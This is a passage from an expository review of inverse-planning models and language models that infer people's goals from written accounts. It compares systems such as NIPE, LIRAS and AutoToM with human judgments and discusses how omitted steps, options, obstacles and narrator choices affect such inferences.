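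The experiments also don't show how much the equation adds to the language model. Neither the main results nor the supplement reports a test in which Llama, or any other language model, answered the participants' questions directly. Zhang and colleagues ran that kind of test for AutoToM. Both simpler models use the same lists and scores from Llama as the full model, so the comparison between equations is fair, but a language model answering alone might have predicted people's judgments just as well.

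Chen and colleagues also did not check Llama's lists against alternatives that people would think of, and they rely on earlier work to support this use of language models. Llama also had considerable help in finding the relevant alternative. In Experiments 1a and 2a, the story mentions the knives or their equivalent. In the other four experiments, participants judged which of two descriptions of the surroundings was more likely, and Llama's prompt included these questions. Finding the relevant alternative would be harder in a story that someone wrote for another purpose. Even with this help, predictions about the surroundings varied more between Llama's repeated lists than predictions about desire or intimacy did.

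All the participants lived in the United States, the stories are set there, and Llama was instructed to answer as an American. In some cultures, eating from a communal dish, kissing a new acquaintance on the cheek or revealing one's salary is normal even in fairly formal relationships. Chen and colleagues suggest that the form of the equation may hold across cultures, but with different risk scores. They warn that instructing a language model to answer as someone from another culture would not fully correct its bias towards Western norms.

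Treating the two people as one planner also leaves out anyone who goes along with something reluctantly. If Josh shares the hot dog only because he is too polite to refuse Carissa, the model cannot represent his discomfort separately from hers.

People may also share food to bring about a closer relationship. In the study by Hung and colleagues, the model that best fitted the judgments assumed that people choose how to share partly to show the other person how close they think the two of them are. It explained 85% of the variation, compared with 80% for the best model without this motive. The newer equation has no term for this motive, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that risky actions can help create intimacy. If two people on a first date bite from the same burrito because they hope to become a couple, the bite will count in the newer equation as evidence that they already are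 one.

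## How closely the models match human readers

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Ying and colleagues compared their systems with language models answering alone. They tested NIPE this way in 2023 and LIRAS in 2025, the latter with images as well as text. Both systems, which use a planner, matched people better overall than the language models did. In 2025, though, a language model that reasons step by step matched people as closely as LIRAS did on about half of the tests.

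### The trophy puzzles

NIPE's test had 18 written puzzles in four versions. In the simplest version, any key opens any door. Two others use coloured keys. In one, a key opens doors of its own colour, and in the other, it opens doors of a different colour. The fourth version has no doors and describes distances and steps, as in the puzzle where Alice walks 4 steps south.

Ying and colleagues recruited 46 native English speakers from the US and the UK and showed each one seven puzzles. Participants had to wait 45 seconds before answering, or 90 seconds if the puzzle was about distances. They rated every trophy from 1 to 7, which gave 54 average ratings to compare with each model's answers.

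Six participants were excluded because their favourite trophy matched the majority's in fewer than 30% of their puzzles, or at most two of seven. The figure of 46 participants probably includes these six, since 40 people rating seven puzzles each would give about 15.6 ratings per puzzle, within the reported range of 14 to 16, whereas 46 people would give 17.9. The exclusion rule is a reasonable way to remove people who were guessing, since a random choice among three trophies would match the majority about a third of the time. But it could also have removed someone who consistently misread the rule about keys, while a language model that made the same mistake stayed in the comparison.

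GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the same instructions and puzzles as the participants, and Ying and colleagues averaged 30 answers from each model for every puzzle. These are the correlations with people's average ratings:

| Model | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| NIPE | 0.927 | 0.877 to 0.953 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.658 | 0.403 to 0.790 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.100 | −0.145 to 0.361 |

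GPT-3.5 also translates the puzzles into code for NIPE. Its own answers were almost unrelated to people's, but a planner using the code it wrote produced answers that closely matched them.

GPT-4's answers agreed well with people's when any key opened any door and when the colours had to match, but much less well when the colours had to differ.

On the different-colour puzzles, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated negatively with people's, as they would if they were based on a rule that the colours had to match. GPT-4's correlation was close to zero because its ratings agreed with people's on some puzzles and were nearly the opposite on others. NIPE could also get the rule wrong, but the mistake would be in the code for unlocking a door, where a person could find it.

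Both language models also misjudged Alice's 4 steps south, rating silver the most likely goal. People and NIPE strongly favoured bronze because she had walked past the silver trophy. Ying and colleagues suggest that the models may have chosen silver because it was closer to Alice, but it was closer only at the start. After her fourth step she was one step from both the silver and bronze trophies, so only her route showed which one she wanted.

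Both language models date from March 2023, and the prompts asked for ratings without step-by-step reasoning. Ying and colleagues note that such reasoning might have helped, and that the models may also have responded to superficial cues, such as gold being worth more than silver. The results are therefore weak evidence of how later models would do on the same puzzles.

### LIRAS and a reasoning model

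For LIRAS, the comparison included o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that works through a problem before answering. Every system received images of the agent's movements together with written instructions. Ying and colleagues used three kinds of scenario:

- **Food trucks (78 scenarios).** A student who can't see the whole campus walks around it looking for lunch. The questions are about which trucks the student expected to find and which food the student wanted.
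- **Astronauts (47 scenarios).** An astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain on the way to a space station and may pick up packages. The questions are about how hard each terrain is to cross and how much each package is worth to the astronaut.
- **Key mazes (110 scenarios).** A player collects keys to reach one of several gems, under one of four rules about keys. In 30 of the mazes, a second player helps the first.

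The human ratings for the food trucks and astronauts came from earlier studies, which published only averages. For the mazes, Ying and colleagues recruited 100 people, 20 for each version. Participants rated every gem from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled each person's ratings to add up to 1. The researchers excluded 13 people who gave high ratings to every gem.

The table shows each system's correlation with the average human ratings. The third column of results comes from a test in which a language model did the inference in place of LIRAS's planner. The last column shows how well two halves of the participants agreed.

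| Question | LIRAS | o3 | LIRAS without its inference engine | Two halves of the participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 | – |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 | – |
| Astronauts: rewards | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 | – |
| Astronauts: terrain costs | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 | – |
| Mazes: one key per door | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Mazes: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
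| Mazes: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Mazes: key of a different colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.80 |
| Mazes: two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

LIRAS is clearly ahead of o3 on both food-truck questions and on the astronauts' rewards, where their confidence intervals don't overlap. Its lead on reusable keys is less certain because there were only 16 of those mazes, and the intervals (0.61 to 0.83 for LIRAS and 0.34 to 0.69 for o3) overlap. On the other five rows the two systems are within 0.06 of each other, and o3 is ahead on three. o3 had no particular difficulty with the different-colour rule, which GPT-4 had made errors with in the written puzzles.

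It isn't obvious why o3 could judge how hard terrain was to cross but not how much an astronaut wanted a package. One possibility is that a single choice often reveals the difficulty of the terrain, since an astronaut who walks around a patch of ground probably finds it hard to cross. To judge how much the astronaut wants a package, an observer has to weigh the package against the whole detour. The food-truck questions are similar because an observer has to infer beliefs and desires together.

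Some of o3's errors may have come from misreading the pictures. LIRAS had an advantage in reading them because it examined each image one grid cell at a time. When Ying and colleagues asked o3 to justify its answers, they found factual mistakes and illogical statements even where its ratings resembled people's. o3 might have come closer to LIRAS with a clear written account of the same events, but Ying and colleagues did not test this.

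Both LIRAS and o3 fall well short of the noise ceiling on the mazes, although Ying and colleagues describe LIRAS's results as roughly at it. The average judgments of two halves of the human participants correlate at between 0.73 and 0.80, so a perfect model should reach a correlation of about 0.92 to 0.94 with the average across all participants.

### Leaving only the inference to the language model

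A language model might do badly on these questions because it misunderstands the rules, or because it understands them but can't work out what they imply. To separate these explanations, Ying and colleagues ran LIRAS up to the point of inference. They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the original scenario and the formal model it had written, and asked it for the ratings instead of using the inverse-planning program.

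Across the nine rows of the table, the average correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.24. Gemini averaged 0.17 without the formal model, so having the rules and possibilities written out hardly helped. It improved the correlation somewhat on four of the five kinds of maze but lowered it on the different-colour mazes.

The main obstacle for Gemini therefore seems to have been the calculation. In each maze, for example, an observer has to compare whole routes through locked doors for every gem. A language model that skips these comparisons can't reliably produce the right answer, even if it interprets the rules correctly.

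This result applies to one fairly small model that doesn't reason at length. In Ying and colleagues' tests, o3 averaged 0.72 on the mazes without the formal models, compared with 0.76 for LIRAS. A stronger language model can evidently do much of the formal models' work itself, at least when the agent can see the whole maze.

### Comparisons with newer models

No published study appears to have tested a current reasoning model and an inverse-planning model on the same written accounts and scored both against graded human judgments. The closest comparisons from 2026 use pictures or animations, and their language models are already somewhat outdated.

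*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) reports one of these comparisons, which involves GPT-5. Participants saw a hand pick up one or two blocks from a pile and judged which of two finished structures the person was trying to build. In other trials they saw the finished structure and judged which blocks the person had picked up first. The researchers' model, GenEA, simulates the person's movements and the effects of gravity, and assigns lower probability to plans that take more energy.

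GenEA's predictions correlated at 0.88 with the average ratings of 60 people. In a second experiment, on whether someone had used one hand or two, the correlation was 0.93. Shah and colleagues report that GenEA did significantly better than GPT-5 and every other alternative in both experiments.

Much of GenEA's advantage came from simulating physics. In some trials, removing one block lets another fall into its final position, so the person needs only one hand. A version of the model without gravity could not predict this and matched people less well. GPT-5 had to work out the same physics from still images, and the prompt for these experiments asked it to answer with only a number from 1 to 100. Its weaker performance may therefore be a poor guide to how well it infers goals from a written account that says which blocks fell.

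In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with an inverse-planning model called SIMPLE on 100 animations of two shapes that help, hinder or ignore each other. SIMPLE guesses the shapes' goals, relationship and strength, simulates how they would then move, and favours guesses whose simulated paths are close to the observed ones. It matched the judgments of 200 participants better than Gemini did.

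A program had generated the animations, so Ying and colleagues knew the true goals and could also check whether the judgments were correct. People identified the goals correctly 78% of the time. SIMPLE did about as well as people in most kinds of scenario, but it was right only 59% of the time when the shapes were competing for the same object, compared with 76% for people. It often inferred that one shape's only goal was to obstruct the other.

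A language model can also differ from people by being more accurate. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI models gave probabilities for where someone would believe an object was. Adults who know an object's true location tend to overestimate the chance that an uninformed person will think it is there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 gave nearly perfect answers and showed no such bias, while GPT-4o-mini spread its probability over the places where the object could really be. The task did not involve inferring anything from actions, but it shows that as language models improve, they can reason correctly without matching people's answers.

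### What a high correlation shows

NIPE's correlation of 0.927 comes from only 18 puzzles. The three probabilities for each puzzle add up to 1, so the 54 data points are not independent, and they average fewer than 14 per version of the rules. The figure also can't be compared directly with Chen and colleagues' correlations of about 0.99, because they averaged people's answers across 16 stories before calculating the correlations.

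The scenarios also suit planners because each has a short list of goals, explicit rules and an agent who moves in separate steps. Ying and colleagues chose the food truck and astronaut scenarios partly because hand-built models already matched people's judgments about them. They wanted to know whether LIRAS could write such models itself, and the results suggest that it can. These tests don't address whether inverse planning describes how people read an ordinary story.

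A close match on one set of scenarios may not carry over to another, even if the underlying problem is the same. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) showed this with two tasks in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. In one, a character can take fruit from a box beside him or from a basket about 50 steps away. He has beliefs about what each contains and likes or dislikes each kind of fruit. The other task replaces the containers with film screenings that start in 5 or 90 minutes, and the fruit with action films and romances.

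On both the fruit task and the film task, GPT-4o's predictions of what the character would do agreed best with a model that combines beliefs, desires and costs in the way people are thought to. But its predictions on the two tasks correlated at only 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 for its inferences about what the character believed and 0.18 for its inferences about what he liked.

Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable, because waiting an extra 85 minutes is a much greater burden than walking 50 steps. Newer models may also be more consistent than the May 2024 version of GPT-4o that Muchovej and colleagues tested. Still, the low figure for likes and dislikes is a reason for caution when using a language model to infer preferences. An inverse-planning program applies the same choice rule to fruit and films, so any difference between its answers must come from the costs, probabilities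 or options it was given.

Response times can also make a model more convincing as an account of how people think. Shah and colleagues found that participants took longer to answer when GenEA gave the two options similar probabilities. The correlation was −0.54 in the first experiment and −0.59 in the second. GenEA explained more of the variation in response times than people's own ratings did, although in the second experiment the version without gravity did equally well.

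### Average ratings and answer keys

Averaging readers' ratings can hide disagreement about what the text means. If half of the readers take "a yellow and red door" to mean two doors and rate the silver trophy 7, while the other half take it to mean one door and rate the trophy 1, the average is 4. A model that gave silver an intermediate probability would match this average but none of the readers. NIPE, which uses only the two-door reading, would match half of the readers but get a worse score.

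*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing a model with the whole range of people's answers. It also raises a more basic problem, which is that multiple-choice benchmarks usually count only one answer to each question as correct, and people may not choose that answer. AutoToM's average score of 80.9%, for example, is how often it chose the answer in the key. If people would have chosen differently, a high score is poor evidence that a system understands stories as they do.

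Ying and colleagues tested 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on 117 people. Participants rated each possible answer on a slider from 0 to 100, then rated their confidence. Their responses agreed with the benchmarks' answer keys 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement was highest, at 88%, for simple ethical questions. It was 45%, worse than guessing, for questions about whether a remark was supportive.

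Two of the nine benchmarks, BigToM and a set of ambiguous stories from ToMBench, test reasoning about mental states. If all nine count equally in the average, the figures for the other seven imply that people agreed with the answer key on these two about 68% of the time. AutoToM scored 86.9% on BigToM, so it may agree with that benchmark's key more often than a typical reader does.

Low agreement doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong, because each question had only about ten respondents, some of whom may have been careless, and most of them could agree with the key even if several did not. The evidence is stronger when the average response contradicts the key. One benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated it 69 on average, on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

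Many responses were also near the middle of the scale, and people were often confident in them. An answer key with one right answer can't represent such judgments. Graded ratings would show, for instance, whether readers were as sure as AutoToM was about Mark and the salmon.

Ying and colleagues argue that benchmark designers should keep ambiguous questions, which many benchmarks remove, and find out why people's answers vary. After Alice's third step south, her actions fit both silver and bronze, so readers may be unsure which she wants. In the yellow and red door example, readers may each be sure of the answer but have different doors in mind.

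## What happens when the description leaves things out

In most of the scenarios so far, researchers wrote the description themselves and included nearly everything the inference needs. Other writers leave out steps, options, obstacles and what people knew at the time. A full Bayesian reader would consider every complete course of events h that a description D might be reporting, including the surroundings as well as the agent's actions:

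P(D | g) = Σₕ P(h | g) × P(D | h)

The first factor, which contains the action likelihood, is the probability of those events if the agent has goal g. The second is the observation model, the probability of these words given those events. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior.

Suppose the text about Alice says only "Alice walked south", without the number of steps. The gold trophy is still 2 steps east of her, the silver 3 steps south and the bronze 5 steps south. As in the earlier four-step table, β is 1, the prior favours nearby trophies, and there is no pick-up action. Suppose also that, whatever her goal, the narrator is equally likely to report her first one, two, three or four steps, and writes "Alice walked south" if all the reported steps went south.

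| Length of the walk | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Probability of this length, given the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 11% | 55% | 33% | 44% |
| 2 steps | 1% | 62% | 37% | 28% |
| 3 steps | 0.1% | 62% | 37% | 20% |
| 4 steps | 0.01% | 37% | 63% | 8% |
| Unknown, 1 to 4 steps | 5% | 57% | 38% | |

The last row comes from averaging the four action likelihoods for each trophy and then applying Bayes' rule. Averaging the four posteriors evenly instead would give 54% for silver and 43% for bronze, which is wrong because it treats a one-step walk and a four-step walk as equally likely. Alice could have turned at every step, so a long walk due south is less likely than a short one.

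A system that guesses a single way to complete the description returns one of the first four rows. It favours silver if it guesses one step and bronze if it guesses four. Its output doesn't show that the number of steps was a guess.

Guessing a missing detail is harmless when one completion is far more probable than the rest, or when all the plausible ones lead to the same conclusion. For example, assuming two steps or three gives almost identical answers. NIPE's use of a single random map was also harmless in pilot runs, partly because players lose points for picking up more keys than they need. Taking a key therefore suggests that Alice needs it, wherever it was. Without that rule, she might pick up any key on her path, so the key's position would matter a great deal.

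LIRAS also relies on a single formal model for each scenario. Ying and colleagues found that the versions of a scenario's model that ran successfully differed very little in meaning, and they attributed this to the scenarios being fully specified. The evidence that one model is enough therefore comes from descriptions that researchers wrote to be complete.

### Missing steps

In the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues, the observer sees every step up to the present. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) allows any number of unobserved actions before, between and after the observed ones, and requires only that the observed actions occur in the agent's plan in the order they were observed.

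For each goal, an ordinary planner runs twice. It finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then:

P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β·Δ))

If "Alice walked south" means that her first step went south, the lowest-cost plan for silver that includes this step has a cost of 3, and the lowest-cost plan that avoids it has a cost of 5. The formula gives the step a probability of 0.88 for silver, and the same for bronze. For gold, the costs are 4 and 2, and the probability is 0.12. Combined with the prior, these probabilities reproduce the first row of the table. The planner completes each journey by the lowest-cost route, so the calculation leaves out the possibility that she may already have walked past the silver trophy.

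The method needs only two planner runs per goal because it replaces the sum over plans with its largest term. In Ramírez and Geffner's example of the resulting error, a goal has four equally efficient plans, and only one of them includes the observed actions. The probability of those actions given the goal should be 1/4, but the formula gives 1/2. Similarly, the man's choice of the north exit from the station's four should favour the park over a stroll by four to one, but the formula would favour it by only about two to one. Ramírez and Geffner consider the approximation reasonable when efficient plans are much more likely than inefficient ones and the best plans with and without the observed actions are unique or differ in efficiency.

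An earlier version, *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009), kept only the goals for which some optimal plan included the observations, so one wasteful step could eliminate every goal. This would be a serious problem with written accounts, where a step may seem wasteful only because the writer left out the reason for it.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the probabilistic version on six kinds of problem by generating a plan for a hidden goal and giving the program between 10% and 100% of its actions. In one kind, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, usually in 10 or 11 actions. With 10% of the actions, which is about one, the true word was always among those the program ranked highest, but on average six words tied for first place. With half of the actions, about two words tied. In a package-delivery problem with ten possible goals, 30% of the actions were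 enough in most cases for a single goal to rank highest. Each of these figures is based on 15 problems and comes from an optimal planner.

A program can therefore recover an agent's goal without seeing most of its actions, if the rest are informative. But the tests used a sample of the actions, whereas a writer who mentions one action in ten has chosen it for a reason, and the formula doesn't account for that reason.

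Where an account stops can also matter. In one of the trophy puzzles, any key opens any door, and the gold trophy is behind two doors, the silver behind one, and the bronze behind none. The text says that Alice picked up one key. If it covers all the keys she will collect, silver is the obvious answer. But if she is after gold and the account could have stopped after either key, there is a 50% chance that it would mention only one. If gold and silver were equally likely at the start and bronze is excluded, the probability of silver is then 67%.

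Planning researchers have a general tool for such cases, the sensor model, which specifies how likely an observer is to receive each possible observation. *Observation Decoding with Sensor Models* uses one to calculate the probability of what the observer perceives when an agent takes an action or visits a state, and allows a single observation to include several facts. Applying this to prose would require the probability of a sentence, which is much harder to specify than the probability of a sensor reading.

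### Missing options

A story may leave out which options someone noticed, as well as the options they turned down. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She doesn't notice that the shop also has a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and small portions.

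The sum over courses of events can include this uncertainty. Suppose the shopper has to buy one pack and is equally likely to prefer either one by 2 units of value. With β at 1, if she chose the flashy pack after seeing both, the probability that she prefers it rises from 50% to 88%. If she saw only that pack, the probability stays at 50%. An observer who considers both situations equally likely should arrive at 63%.

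Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in simulations. A simulated person chose the best available route across a grid containing patches of lava, and a robot inferred how the person valued avoiding lava and keeping the journey short. The robot sometimes had the wrong idea of which routes the person could choose from. The researchers then let it plan its own route and calculated its regret, the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. They ran 24 cases of each of five kinds of mistake:

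| What the robot assumed about the options | Was the best route open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some added | No | 2.06 |

A negative figure means that the mistaken robot did slightly better. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so most mistakes had no effect on the robot's behaviour. The robot tended to be overconfident when it assumed too few options and underconfident when it assumed too many.

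The last row has a high average because regret was very high in a few cases, reaching 24.7. In the worst case, a person with two bad routes takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the other bad route and assumes that the person could have taken several shorter routes with less lava. It therefore infers that the person wanted a long walk through lava, when the person was trying to avoid lava.

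Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. This is only partly reassuring for written accounts, because the observer in the shopper's case does assume too many options, including a better one that the shopper didn't know about, as in the fourth row. A language model that lists what a character could have done can easily make this mistake, because it has plenty of time to think of clever alternatives and the character may have had no time. The simulations also chose most of the sets of options at random, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

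One test used a more realistic bias. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "end". The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, and assumed that the person had rejected it. This one extra route made the robot's inference very inaccurate, with a regret of 0.67.

### Missing obstacles

An efficient action can look wasteful if the text omits an obstacle. Suppose a wall blocks Alice's way east and she can get round it only on the south side. The gold trophy is then 4 steps away instead of 2, and south is the best first step for all three trophies. Her first step south therefore doesn't distinguish between them, and gold keeps its prior probability of 32%. An observer who doesn't know about the wall would lower gold's probability to 11%.

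If the text mentions a wall but leaves out a gap in it, going round the wall seems like the only way to reach whatever is behind it, even though the agent had a shorter route and didn't take it. Baker and colleagues' participants could see such a gap, but a reader would know about it only if the writer mentioned it.

Readers can sometimes infer an unmentioned obstacle from a detour, as Chen and colleagues' participants did when they concluded that the knives must be far away. If a reader knows that Alice wants gold and gives the wall a 50% chance of being there, her first step south raises that chance to 89%. NIPE can't make this inference because it fixes the map before it processes her actions, so it has to treat any detour as evidence against a goal or as a mistake. To treat a detour as evidence about the surroundings, the program would have to keep several possible maps and update their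 probabilities together with those of the goals.

If the instructions for LIRAS omit an obstacle as obvious as a building, its planner may treat a walk around the building as a detour. Ying and colleagues suggest giving the system structured prior assumptions about how environments work, so that it could infer such constraints when the text omits them.

### Missing beliefs

Ramírez and Geffner's probabilistic method assumes that both the agent and the observer know the whole initial situation. With written accounts, both parts of that assumption often fail. The reader doesn't know everything about the scene, and may not know how much of it the agent could see.

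In the original puzzle, Alice's fourth step south is evidence for bronze because she walks away from the silver trophy. But if the silver trophy is under a cloth and she thinks it is further south, wanting silver would lead her to take the same four steps. With the prior unchanged, the probability of bronze falls from 63% to 38%. A text that describes only her movements would fit both cases.

In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011), Ramírez and Geffner extend their approach to agents who can't fully observe their surroundings and whose actions have uncertain outcomes. LIRAS can represent such agents too, but its language model first has to infer from the text whether the agent sees everything. If it infers that the agent does, the program leaves out the agent's beliefs, since they would always match the real situation. When the text doesn't specify what the agent can see, this setting is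 a guess too, and the agent's later actions can't correct it.

### Accounts written by a machine

In the LIRAS study, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o wrote accounts of the key mazes for AutoToM, a text-only system. The accounts were so often inaccurate or incomplete that Ying and colleagues decided a comparison with LIRAS would be unfair and reported no score for AutoToM. The trial therefore provides no evidence about how well AutoToM itself reasons.

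In the maze where the player goes up and then right, Gemini got the movements wrong and didn't mention any keys, doors or gems. Even with the movements corrected, nobody could have inferred a goal from its account. GPT-4o invented a motive as well as the keys, describing the player as moving up "to get a better view", though the images show only the movement.

Summing over courses of events can account for omissions like Gemini's by including many possible mazes, although the result would be very uncertain. Inventions like GPT-4o's need a different observation model. If a narrator never says anything false, P(D | h) is zero whenever the events contradict the description, and the program can discard those events. With a narrator like GPT-4o, the program would have to keep them and estimate how often the narrator makes things up. Both language models are now old, and newer ones may describe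 mazes better, but human witnesses also misremember what they saw.

### Verbs that already name a goal

People put motives into their accounts too, often with a single verb. "Alice reached for the silver trophy" and "Alice stretched out her arm towards the silver trophy" could describe the same movement, but the first also describes what she was trying to do. "Searched", "chased" and "avoided" convey goals in the same way.

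The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In her example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. He is moving his arm, operating a pump, filling a tank and poisoning the residents, and he may intend some of these without intending all. A narrator who chooses one of these descriptions may be taking a position on what the man intended.

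Verbs like "reached for" can imply a goal, which creates a problem for the translation step in systems like NIPE. If the language model turns "reached for the silver trophy" into a movement, it loses the information in the verb. If it turns the phrase into a goal, there is nothing left to infer. The problem is less visible in systems that take the action likelihood from a language model, such as AutoToM. The language model may rate the sentence as likely for someone who wants silver because the words match, without reasoning about alternatives or costs. A correct answer would then show that the model had understood the verb, which is useful but isn't inverse planning.

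The weight given to the verb should depend on what the narrator knew. If Alice told the narrator what she wanted, or if the narrator invented her, "heading for the bronze trophy" is strong evidence in its own right. The observation model must then depend on the goal as well as the events, so P(D | h) becomes P(D | h, g). But if the narrator is a bystander who inferred her goal from watching her walk, the verb reflects the same steps that the program will analyse.

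Suppose a bystander writes "Alice walked 4 steps south, heading for the bronze trophy". The steps alone favour bronze over silver by 1.7 to 1, which gives bronze a probability of 63%. A program that treated "heading for" as separate evidence, favouring bronze by another 5 to 1, would raise this to 90%. It would count the four steps twice, once directly and once through the bystander's interpretation of them.

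Ignoring the bystander's verb would also be a mistake if the text leaves out something the bystander saw. For example, the sentence "Alice walked south, heading for the bronze trophy" doesn't give the number of steps. If the bystander reasons as the model does and always names the most likely trophy, the program can infer from the phrase how far she walked, because bronze is the most likely trophy only after four steps. The probability of bronze rises from 38% to 63%, the same as if the text had stated the number. The program uses the verb as evidence about the missing steps and counts those steps only once.

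### Modelling what a speaker leaves out

To use omissions as evidence, a model has to represent how people decide what to say. In the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of models from the study of language, speakers balance making their meaning clear to a listener against saying less. A listener who understands this can apply Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice of words, much as inverse planning applies it to actions.

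People seem to fill in what a sensible speaker omits. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, asked 114 participants to monitor four drones with a voice assistant. One version always gave the full message, such as "drone 3, battery low". The other shortened it to "battery low" if an earlier briefing had led the participant to expect that problem. Participants understood the short messages almost as reliably as the full ones and found the problem sooner.

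Das and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people read less into an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than an adult. That seems sensible, since an omission is informative only if the speaker would otherwise have mentioned the missing detail. For example, the fact that Gemini's account of the maze omits keys and gems doesn't suggest that they were irrelevant.

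Two inverse-planning systems already contain a speaker model, though for instructions and not for stories. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, model a person and a robot who are working together to reach a gem. The person may begin by asking for help, for example by saying "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" For each gem, the program works out the probability of such a request in three steps:

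1. It finds the best joint plan for reaching the gem.
2. It drops ordinary movements from the plan and keeps the actions that the robot would need to know about, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key.
3. If any such actions remain, the person probably speaks, and GPT-3 estimates how likely they are to express those actions in the words of the request. If none remain, the person probably says nothing.

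The person's silence is therefore evidence that they want a gem they can reach without help. The model's inferences correlated at 0.96 with those of participants who saw the same 20 scenarios. Both the model and the participants reached a conclusion sooner with the instructions than with the movements alone.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that also allows for incomplete requests. In their model, the speaker mentions only a random selection of the important actions in the plan. CLIPS then adds up the probabilities of all the commands that could have led to the words it received:

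P(u | π) = Σ_c P(u | c) × P(c | π)

Here u is the utterance, π is the speaker's plan, and c is a command, the part of the plan that the speaker chose to express. This is a small working version of the sum over courses of events. In one example, the person asks for "the red key" when there are several red keys. CLIPS infers which one fits the person's movements and likely goal, and picks it up.

A similar model for stories would start with a possible course of events, select the parts a narrator would find worth mentioning, and use a language model to estimate the probability of the wording. For example, it might include a narrator who leaves out the number of steps only one time in five when Alice has walked past a trophy. "Alice walked south" would then be slightly better evidence of a short walk, and the probability of bronze would fall from 38% to 36%. The change is small because a four-step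 walk was already unlikely.

The choice of what counts as important has a larger effect. The filter in the 2023 model removes every step in an ordinary direction, so a narrator who followed it would never write "Alice walked south". Ying and colleagues could choose a sensible filter because their mazes contain only a few kinds of action and the speaker wants the robot's help. Narrators may instead want to entertain, excuse or accuse someone, and they would mention different details for each aim. Charniak and Goldman faced the same difficulty with the rope in the closet.

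### Stories designed to guide the reader's inferences

An author of fiction chooses the events as well as the words. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) models a storyteller who picks a character's actions for their effect on an audience that uses inverse planning. In the paper's opening example, a baby could crawl south towards both a piece of candy and a cupcake. An actor playing a baby who wants the cupcake might go west first. This route is worse, but it shows the audience that the baby doesn't want the candy.

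The researchers tested the idea with animations of a robot and a weaker character, a cube of cheese. Each may want to reach a particular tile, and the robot may also want to help or hinder the cheese. When a helpful robot simply acted efficiently, the cheese reached its tile by itself and the robot went to its own, so the robot seemed indifferent. The researchers then searched for the sequence of events that made the simulated audience most confident, at every moment, that the robot was helping. In the new version, the robot pushes the cheese to its tile and steps back. In one of their studies, viewers were nine times as likely to identify the characters' relationship correctly from such animations as from the efficient ones.

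Inverse planning should often work better on a well-told story than on an accurate record of real behaviour, because the storyteller has removed much of the ambiguity. The story could still mislead a program about anything other than the goal. If the program takes the baby's detour at face value, it may infer that the baby is careless or that something blocked the direct route, even though the detour was for the audience's benefit.

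Storytellers can also choose how chance events turn out. In the model of the kitchen where the animations take place, the cheese's attempts to move succeed only 60% of the time, but the search could choose whether each attempt worked. Likewise, a writer may make a character miss a train for the sake of the plot, and the real frequency of late trains is then a poor guide to what the event means.

The same method can produce misdirection. Chandra and colleagues asked for an animation in which the robot appears helpful in the first half and turns out to be hostile in the second. The robot pushes the cheese to a tile, as if to help, and then keeps pushing until it has trapped the cheese against a wall. *Storytelling as Inverse Inverse Planning* extends the approach to irony and flashbacks, and draws on the literary theorist Karin Kukkonen's idea that a story releases information gradually to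 shape what its audience believes. Halfway through the robot's story, a program that inferred helpfulness would reach the same wrong conclusion as the audience. To predict the betrayal, it would need to take into account the kind of story as well as the robot's actions so far.

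## When the people described do not act rationally

Readers of a written account of someone's actions may be wrong about what that person wanted. Researchers scored most of the models described so far against readers' judgments, so a model that matched those judgments closely could still be wrong about the person. One of the few exceptions is the test in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues knew which gem each player was after.

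### Predicting choices and interpreting them

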